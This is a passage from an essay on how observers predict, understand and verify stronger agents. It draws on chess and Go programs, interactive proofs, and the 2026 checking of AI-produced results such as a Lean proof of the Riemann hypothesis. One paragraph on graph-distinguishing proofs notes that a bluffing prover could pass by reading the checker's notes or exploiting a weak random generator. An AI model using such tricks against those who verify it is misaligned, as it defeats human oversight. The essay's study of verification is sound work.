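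Stronger human players are slightly easier for these programs to predict. *Otter* (2026) reports 54.7% accuracy for players rated up to 1600 and 57.1% for masters. Strong players choose good moves more consistently, so there are fewer plausible moves to consider. This is compatible with Vinge's Principle because the programs have learned from millions of games by players like these. Whether greater skill makes an agent more or less predictable can depend on whether the observer can follow its choices.

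### Is surprise proportional to the gap in intelligence?

Yampolskiy proposes as a heuristic that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He doesn't test this. Chess ratings allow a rough test, though they measure something much narrower than intelligence.

In Regan and Haworth's results, disagreement with the engine fell much more slowly than the gap in rating. Players rated 1600 disagreed with the engine 57% of the time, compared with 52% for players rated 2200 and 47% for players rated 2500. If disagreement were proportional to the gap, the last two figures would be about 25% and 9%.

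Measuring the gap in a unit other than rating points would not make surprise proportional to it. On any scale, proportionality implies no surprise when the gap is zero, yet players about as strong as the engine still disagreed with it 44% of the time. Using Bayesian surprise doesn't solve this problem, because an unexpected move by an equally strong player is still a reason to look at the move again.

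The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that surprise tends to increase with the gap when the agents are otherwise similar. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the strongest version of Stockfish agreed with the weakest one on 45% of moves, and with the next strongest one shown on 69%. It agreed with Leela on 23% of moves at an early stage of Leela's training and 47% at a late stage.

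Differences in how agents work can matter more than differences in strength. The Maia networks trained to imitate players rated 1100 and 1900 agreed on 65% of moves, while the strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela in the comparison agreed on only 47%. Someone who knows how strong an unfamiliar AI is, but not how it chooses its actions, may therefore have little idea how often it will surprise them.

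The gap also varies between positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through Black's defences. A person can see that the game will be drawn, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Stockfish is rated about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any person has reached. An observer who is far weaker overall can therefore still forecast some results better than the engine does.

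In a game, surprise also has an upper limit. If there are 20 legal moves, a forecaster can keep her surprisal to 4.32 bits by giving each move the same probability, however strong her opponent is. If only one move is legal, her surprisal is zero. Surprise therefore can't keep growing in proportion to the gap in ability.

An agent's competence also has a limit, because more intelligence can't improve its results once it plays perfectly. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so an agent a thousand times more intelligent could surprise them only by its choice between equally good moves. In draughts, Chinook's proof shows where the limit is, but people playing without help remain below it.

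Neither limit helps a forecaster much in an open domain. She can't list all the options, so an agent may do something to which she gave no probability. She also doesn't know what perfect performance would look like, so she can't tell how far below it people are.

### What AlphaZero rediscovered

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It still rediscovered much of what people already knew, which suggests that superior play has a fair amount in common with human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) tracked the openings that people play most often and found that AlphaZero discovered each of them during training.

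To examine how this happened, McGrath and colleagues estimated the value that AlphaZero's network placed on each type of piece. After 128,000 of a million training steps, the values had moved close to those taught in chess books. The network learned the standard openings soon after it learned that pieces were valuable. When White advances the king's pawn two squares, Black has four especially popular replies. The untrained network gave them a total probability of 20%, since they are four of 20 legal moves. By 60,000 steps, the total was about 80%.

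AlphaZero didn't follow the same path as human players, however. Recorded games show people starting with a strong preference for one first move and gradually trying others. AlphaZero began with no preference and narrowed its choices, though its average surprisal was still between 2.8 and 3.0 bits at the end of training. (Some of this came from randomness added during training.)

AlphaZero also quickly came to prefer the Berlin defence, a reply to one of the oldest openings. People had long considered this defence slightly inferior, until Kramnik, who worked on the study, showed its value in games at the highest level. But AlphaZero's preference for it depended partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained four versions from different random starting points. Two chose the Berlin defence about 90% of the time, and the other two chose an older reply almost as often. Neither reply is clearly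 better, so someone who knew everything about one version could still have wrongly predicted the reply of another version of the same strength.

The overlap suggests that what people learn about a domain can help them predict a much stronger agent. A grandmaster who had never seen AlphaZero play could have predicted that it would value a queen above a rook and would often open with the king's or queen's pawn. Predicting its moves in a complicated position would be much harder. Openings are also the part of chess that people have studied most, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make the same comparison for later stages.

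### Why Go was different

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in the same way, also rediscovered the basic tactics and common corner patterns that people use, according to Rose-Hulman (2024), a set of course slides. It learned them in an unusual order, though, learning "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn early, only much later in training. DeepMind (2017) reports that the program also developed unconventional strategies and new moves that went beyond those in AlphaGo's earlier matches, including the famous move 37.

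These programs changed how professionals play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then improved substantially after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016.

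Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, it scored about 0.09 points lower. Copying the programs' moves doesn't fully explain the improvement, because moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves and mostly came after players could use open-source programs themselves.

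Even so, about 40% of the professionals' moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's first choice. A Go player can have hundreds of legal moves, so a random guess would almost never match. Professionals had understood much of the game before 2016, but had been wrong about some moves they trusted.

The difference between chess and Go may exist because Go is the richer domain, which left more for the programs to discover. If so, a still richer domain might hold more surprises. But chess players had been learning from strong engines for about twenty years when AlphaZero appeared, so some of the surprises in chess had already happened. Go professionals met their first superhuman program in 2016. The agreement rates don't show that richness is the cause either, because KataGo was much stronger than the professionals, while the chess engine that Regan and Haworth used was only about as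 strong as the best players in their study.

### Data that would support extrapolating to open domains

A fairer comparison would use the same measure and the same gap in chess and Go. Researchers could test how well players who had never studied with engines predict the moves of programs 200, 400 and 800 points stronger. If predictions were worse in Go at each gap, even after allowing for the number of legal moves, this would support the idea that richness itself makes agents harder to predict. Such players are now rare, but a program could stand in for them. *Matilda* describes a KataGo network that imitates Go players of a chosen strength and period, so researchers could measure how well an imitation of the professionals of 2015 predicts a modern program's moves.

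To extend the result to open domains, observers would have to forecast what agents of different abilities will do in tasks such as running a business or designing a drug, and include a probability for actions they haven't thought of. Researchers could then count how often the agent did something outside the observer's list, and see whether this became more common as the gap grew. In chess and Go, this never happens, because observers can list every legal move from the rules.

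The observers would also have to forecast the result, since an agent that often surprises them may be succeeding or failing. Researchers would also need a way to measure the gap in ability. Chess ratings come from large numbers of games with clear winners, but few businesses or drug projects compete under the same conditions twice. The chess and Go studies don't provide a comparable scale of ability for open domains or a count of the actions that observers had failed to imagine.

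## Understanding a superior move after it has been made

Rates of agreement and surprisal measure only how well an observer predicts a move. She may understand much more once she has seen it.

### Four achievements

An observer can do four things with a stronger player's move:

1. predict it;
2. recognise it as good when somebody shows it to her;
3. explain why it is good, once she has seen what follows;
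4. find moves like it herself in new positions.

People often have one of these abilities without the others. A player who overlooks a checkmate in one move will recognise it as soon as someone points it out. Someone who has memorised an engine's usual opening can predict its next move without knowing what the move is for. A strong player may find a good move by intuition and be unable to explain it. Failing to predict a move is therefore weak evidence that a person can't recognise it, explain it or learn from it.

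In chess, recognising good moves and finding them are closely connected. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a player can reliably tell whether any move shown to her is the best one. She could find the best move herself by checking all 30. If she recognises it only after someone else has played it, something besides the move must be helping her. She may have saved the time needed to check the other 29, seen the moves that followed, or trusted the person who played it.

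### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Early in a game, players usually prefer the third line, which secures points along the edge, or the fourth, which builds influence towards the centre. Pressing down on an opponent from the fifth line lets them secure the points underneath, and most players thought this gave away too much. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, professional commentators first assumed the move was a mistake.

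One of AlphaGo's neural networks suggested moves. The researchers had first trained the program on thousands of expert games, so the probabilities it gave to moves roughly estimated what a person would play. *Neuron Makers*, an online book, puts the network's estimate for move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. At least 325 of the board's 361 points were empty, so someone who knew nothing about Go and considered them equally likely would have given the move about a 1 in 325 chance. The move's surprisal was therefore 8.3 bits for that person and 13.3 bits for a forecaster who used the network's estimate, which means that knowing how people play made this move harder to predict.

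AlphaGo chose the move because its search rated the move highly. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, points out that the estimated value must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability. The search relied partly on random sampling, so even an identical copy of AlphaGo might have played a different move.

Fan Hui, the European champion, reacted differently from the commentators. He had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 five months earlier and had since played hundreds of games against it as a tester. He called the move beautiful and said he had never seen a person play one like it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as "merely a machine", but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move convinced him it was creative.

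Fan and Lee recognised the move's quality, though neither had expected it. But Fan had good reason to think that AlphaGo's strange moves usually worked, so his opinion may have depended partly on who had played this one. To test recognition fairly, a researcher would have to show experts the position without telling them who chose the move.

Go players later explained that the stone's influence over the centre was worth more than the points it conceded. This explanation uses ideas they already had, and implies that they had misjudged the relative value of influence and points. AlphaGo's victory in that game adds little support for the explanation, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and played this move in only one. Its high estimate of the move doesn't support the explanation either, since it shows why AlphaGo chose the move but not what makes the move good.

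### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found ideas inside a chess program stronger than top human players, then tested whether such players could learn them.

Before AlphaZero moves, it examines many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the activity of its network, a long list of numbers, at each step of the chosen continuation and of some rejected ones. They then searched for a weighted sum of these numbers that was at least as high at every step of the chosen continuation as at the same step of the rejected ones:

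v · z(chosen, step *t*) ≥ v · z(rejected, step *t*).

Here z is the network's activity, and each v is a list of weights, most of them zero, that represents a candidate concept. The inequality was reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

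To filter these candidate concepts, the researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Next, they compared how accurately they could reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both stages. The comparison suggests that these ideas are less typical of human play, but not that nobody had thought of them.

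Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Afterwards they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
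|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour drew Black's pawn forward and weakened the defences around the king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better off, but it would leave White in a losing position if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its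 four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They note that it had few players, that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the training may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They think this encouragement probably had a limited effect, because players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway.

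A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this, but the study had none. The researchers did include a comparison when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, and the versions trained on random positions from its games improved much less than those trained on a concept.

Such a test would need many more puzzles than the 51 that the four grandmasters attempted after their training. Suppose half of their improvement came from looking for strange moves, so that a comparison group would have reached 36%. Researchers would need about 310 puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from the grandmasters' 47% at the usual 5% significance level.

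### What Go professionals learned

Shin and colleagues analysed a much larger sample, 5.8 million professional moves, but without a controlled experiment. Their quality index is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and after the player's move. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97. Their novelty index is 60 minus the number of the move at which a game first departs from every earlier game in the records. This index rose as players began to leave familiar sequences sooner.

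After superhuman programs appeared, the first new move in a game improved by about 1.1 points on the quality index, and other moves by about 0.6.

Shin and colleagues considered whether players had merely memorised the programs' moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best replies after that point. Yet moves 21 to 50 improved too, as did players' replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped. They also added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the record of earlier games, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. If players had copied their new moves from such games, many of those moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

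These results suggest that professionals learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions. They don't show that the programs caused all of the improvement, or that players could have explained it. KataGo rated the moves, so players who copied its mistakes would appear to improve.

### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

A chess tablebase is a database of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes how Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built one of the first for endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. A program lists every legal position with those pieces and marks the ones that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking positions where a player can give checkmate in one move, then positions where every reply allows this, and so on. The queen-against-rook ending has about 1.9 million positions,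 and the longest win takes 31 moves.

The tablebase settles whether the stronger player's move is good, much as a machine-checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true. But it doesn't provide an explanation that a person can remember and use. Following its moves to checkmate is enough to explain a win in three moves, but with seven pieces on the board, some wins take more than 500. After playing through a 262-move win, the chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that although "every move is the truth", a grandmaster would understand it no better than a beginner.

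Tablebases have also overturned explanations that people trusted. In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a position in which they thought a lone knight could hold out indefinitely against two bishops. More than a century later, according to the endgame magazine EG, Thompson's program Belle showed that the knight's side loses in their position, and that the bishops almost always win this ending. The win can take 66 moves.

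### Walter Browne against Belle

In 1978 Thompson challenged Walter Browne, one of the strongest American grandmasters, to win with the queen while Belle defended with the rook. (Friedel, who watched top players attempt the challenge, remembers it as happening in the early 1980s.) Browne started from a position where perfect play takes 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time and conceded a draw.

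Browne studied the ending and tried again later that month, from a different position that also needed 31 moves. According to the newspaper column *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, he won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX notes that Browne spent the last 16 moves repeatedly creating zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if he could pass but must make a move that harms his position.

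Browne had learned a method good enough to win within the limit, though it took 19 more moves than the tablebase's perfect play required. Chess books now teach this ending in stages, with the attacker driving the enemy king towards the edge and breaking down a series of defensive positions. They sometimes recommend a longer win because it is easier to remember. Understanding a perfect player can therefore mean finding a simpler method that achieves the same result, but nobody has found one for the 262-move win.

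Friedel tells a similar story about Peter Leko, who later became one of the world's leading grandmasters. At 14, Leko was sure he could win with the queen, but he failed against the computer. That night, in bed in the dark, he worked out a method, and the next morning he won without a mistake. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had also failed, but they had tried hurriedly in a press room, so their failure is weak evidence of what they could have learned with more time.

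Beating a perfect defence is still an incomplete test, because someone who has learned to do it may still fail against a defence designed to exploit their habits. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, studied the rules of thumb people use in this ending and wrote a program that chose defensive moves likely to mislead them. People made larger errors on average against it than against a standard tablebase program, so the defence that holds out longest against a perfect attacker is not always the hardest one for a person.

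### Understanding or rationalisation?

People can give a plausible explanation of a move without understanding it. If one of Deep Blue's designers was right about the glitch in 1997, Kasparov saw a deeper strategy in a move the program had chosen at random. A person who knows that a strong player chose a move, or that the player went on to win, can usually think of something good to say about it.

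One way to detect rationalisation is to show experts a mixture of an engine's best moves and slightly inferior ones, and tell them the engine chose every move. If they explain the inferior moves as confidently as the best ones, we can learn little from their explanations about what makes a move good.

A better test is whether the explanation helps people in new positions, as Schut and colleagues tested. Some of these positions should be ones where the idea seems to apply but doesn't. In the bishop puzzle, a player who had learned only that surprising queen sacrifices work would give up the queen whether or not Black's pawn had moved, while a player who understood the idea would check the pawn first. To learn whether the explanation itself helped, researchers would also need a comparison group that had seen the same moves without it.

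A player may pass this test by recognising patterns she can't put into words, as AlphaZero's network does when it suggests a move. Another may understand an idea but fail because she miscalculates when trying to use it. So the test measures whether people have learned something they can use. To find out whether they can also state it, an observer has to ask for their reasons and check those separately.

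An explanation of why a move is good may also be wrong about why the program chose it. McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, which makes it more plausible that an explanation in human terms can describe something the program uses. But finding a concept in the network doesn't show that it affected a particular choice. To test that, researchers would have to change the feature named in the explanation and see whether the program's choice changed as predicted.

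### When the explanation comes too late

Chess players can set up a position again and study it for as long as they like, so a late explanation still helps them in later games. Outside games, an action may be irreversible. For example, if people learn why an action was harmful only after it has driven a species extinct, they can use the lesson elsewhere but can't bring the species back.

Even in chess, it can take a long time to understand a move. The reason for the bishop's detour became clear within a few moves, but Leko needed a night, and players took more than a century to learn that two bishops beat a knight. An observer who has to approve a move beforehand must judge it without this later evidence. If AlphaGo had needed the commentators' permission to play move 37, they might well have refused.

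The observer may be able to ask to see the planned continuation first, as the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's. This would help the observer understand the bishop's detour, but not a plan like the one for the air conditioner, which depends on facts the observer doesn't know.

If she still doesn't understand the plan, her decision depends on how far she trusts the agent and how much she could lose. Suppose a good move would gain *G* compared with doing nothing, a bad one would lose *L*, and she thinks the move is good with probability *p*. Allowing it is worthwhile on average only if

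*L*/*G* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the earlier example of Deep Blue's bad-looking move, the observer who trusted the program was 98.2% sure that the move was good, so she could accept a possible loss of about 55 times the gain. With less trust, she was only 53% sure and should refuse a possible loss of more than about 1.1 times the gain.

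## Checking an answer one could not have found

An observer who can't follow an agent's reasoning can sometimes still check its answer. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in a few minutes, without knowing Cole's method or trusting him.

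A chess player with 30 legal moves could test each one, but testing every candidate is much less useful when there are many more. Someone who tried the prime numbers in order would need more than ten million divisions to reach Cole's first factor. Computer scientists widely believe that for many problems, checking an answer is much faster than any possible method of finding one.

The argument for Vinge's Principle doesn't apply to checking. Anyone who could predict Cole's factors would already have them, but someone checking them only needs to see them. The checker can be far less able than Cole and still be as sure of the result as he is.

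Cole could prove his claim by showing people two numbers. It is less obvious what someone could show to prove that something doesn't exist.

### Two graphs and a secret coin

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if the dots of one can be relabelled so that its lines match those of the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no relabelling turns one into the other. There are only 720 ways to relabel six dots, but about 9 × 10^157 ways to relabel 100.

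Someone who knows that two large graphs are the same can prove it by showing the relabelling. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a way to prove that two graphs differ, in which a powerful prover answers questions from a much weaker checker:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and shows the prover the result.
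3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new toss and a new shuffle.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a capable prover is right every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so even an infinitely intelligent prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

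This is the chance that a bluffing prover passes the test, and the checker still has to combine it with what she believed before. If she had put the chance that the graphs differed at one in a million, 20 correct answers should make her about 51% sure that they do, and another 20 should make her more than 99.999% sure.

The verifier then knows that the graphs differ, but not which feature distinguishes them. She could have predicted every answer of an honest prover, because she tossed the coins. This doesn't contradict Vinge's Principle, since her predictions come from a secret that the prover lacks. If someone else had shuffled the graph, she would not have known the right answer.

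The method works only while the coin tosses stay secret. A prover bluffing about two identical graphs can cheat by reading the checker's notes or working out the pattern in a poor random number generator, but not by thinking harder about the graphs.

### Who wins a game one cannot play well

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved a much more general theorem, known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions on which a prover with unlimited computing power, whom nobody has to trust, can convince a checker who has coins to toss and a modest amount of time. PSPACE is the class of such questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Modest" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

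Many questions about who wins a game with perfect play are in PSPACE, if the game can't last too long. A computer can follow one line of play to its end, then reuse the same memory for the next. This may take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little memory. The theorem therefore implies that a strong enough prover can convince a checker with modest computing power of which player would win, even if the checker plays the game badly.

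Shamir's proof turns the game into arithmetic, roughly by replacing "White has a move" with addition and "for every reply" with multiplication. It builds on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking a huge sum without adding it up. As a small example, let f(x, y) = xy + x + 1, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f add up to 7 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

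1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, 3x + 2. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed.
2. She picks a random x, say 10, for which the formula gives 32. The prover sends f(10, y) = 10y + 11. She tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 + 21 = 32.
3. She picks a random y, say 4, for which the second formula gives 51. She works out f(10, 4) herself, gets 51 and accepts the claim.

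A prover who claimed a total of 8 would have to send a false first formula, such as 4x + 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula gives the right value for at most one x. If the checker picks x at random from 1,000 numbers, she has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that one. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false number in the next step, and the checker calculates the last number herself.

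She saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10^30 terms and she needs only 100 rounds. She can make the risk of error as small as she likes by picking from a larger range of numbers.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to check Deep Blue's moves, because the prover has to know the exact result of perfect play, and Deep Blue only played well enough to beat people. But for questions in PSPACE, no gap in ability is large enough to prevent checking by itself.

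### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how closely the number of primes follows a simple formula.

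Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

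The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had established four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
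- The logic is valid, according to several proof checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement the year before, so nobody had written it to suit this proof. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the check. They therefore didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude.

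The proof took months of expert-guided work to find, but one checker verifies it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80 (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

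Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a version of the AI that had helped to find the proof. But readers don't have to rely on their reports, because the two published their files or scripts and other people repeated the checks.

People understood much less than they had verified. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduced the hypothesis to 13 further claims but did not prove any of them outright. These gaps were in his attempt to restate the argument in classical terms, not in the Lean proof. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected distilling the ideas to take years.

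Readers grasped the outline quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis. On November 25 Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. A mathematician reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would still need more than five months to get through it.

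Some mathematicians doubt that verification of this kind amounts to knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman is right that most people who accept the Riemann hypothesis are trusting somebody, but they are trusting several small programs and the people who ran them, rather than the mathematician and the AI that produced the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test. Friedman mostly wants to understand why such a result is true, and repeating the test cannot provide that understanding.

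### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A second discovery of 2026 was easy to check and almost as easy to understand. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that software uses to sign and encrypt data. Each curve comes from a 20-byte number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked them to produce curves it could break.

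The best available explanation of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who remembered scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", so investigators looked for the phrase. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this theory. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

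*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, checked the answer he had offered a reward for three years earlier. He wrote his own version of the program, which starts the generator at a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time and rejects any that don't produce a valid curve. When the program starts from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the published curves.

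This could hardly be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds. If each second gives 10,000 candidates, there are about 6 × 10^11 candidates, out of 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among the candidates is less than one in 10^36.

Anyone who had thought of drand48 and the clock could have run this test years earlier. The investigators were searching among phrases, but the answer wasn't among them, so testing phrases faster would not have helped.

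The result rules out the specific attack that two cryptographers described in 2017, which required the NSA to choose among about 2^70 seeds. Even if the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 choices. The result doesn't prove that the curves are secure. Valsorda also found no good explanation for why roughly half of the valid seeds that the program produces never appeared in the standard.

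### When the checker's own answer is wrong

Many checks work by comparing an answer with one the checker already has. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which experts supplied along with the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers graded only the final answers, nearly all of which were numbers that an AI could not easily guess.

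OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the internet. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

If an agent makes fewer mistakes than its checker, a disagreement is more likely to be the checker's fault. Suppose the agent is right 98% of the time, the checker is right 92% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on nearly 10% of problems, and in about 80% of those cases only the checker will be wrong. A checker who rejected the agent's answer every time they disagreed would usually be rejecting a correct answer.

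Chandra and colleagues corrected these errors because the disagreement led them to look again. If an AI had made the same mistake as the expert, nobody would have had a reason to check. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and also found broken evaluations.

A right answer may also rest on bad reasoning. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), the strongest models solve more than 95% of problems in quantum field theory, but models sometimes reach a correct answer by steps that don't support it. This may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but anyone who plans to reuse the derivation on a new problem should check the steps as well.

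The checker has a different advantage in the one problem that Astra failed, which shows a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The problem's author could start from the equation and calculate the curve, while Astra had to work backwards. The graph checker has the same advantage when she shuffles a graph and asks which one it was. People can therefore set problems they couldn't solve themselves and still be sure of the answer, if they build the problem from the answer.

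### Criteria, statements and side effects

All these checks need a stated criterion. Multiplication settled Cole's claim because everyone agreed on what would make it true. Nobody has a similar test for whether a research question is worth asking. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has found a suitable theory and asked the right questions. Without a test, an observer has to judge the agent instead of the answer, as patients do with doctors.

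Even a precise criterion may not be the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

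A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed would have believed it did.

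A computer can check a formal proof, but people still have to read the statement it proves. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines, although they rely on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. These include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, which Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully.

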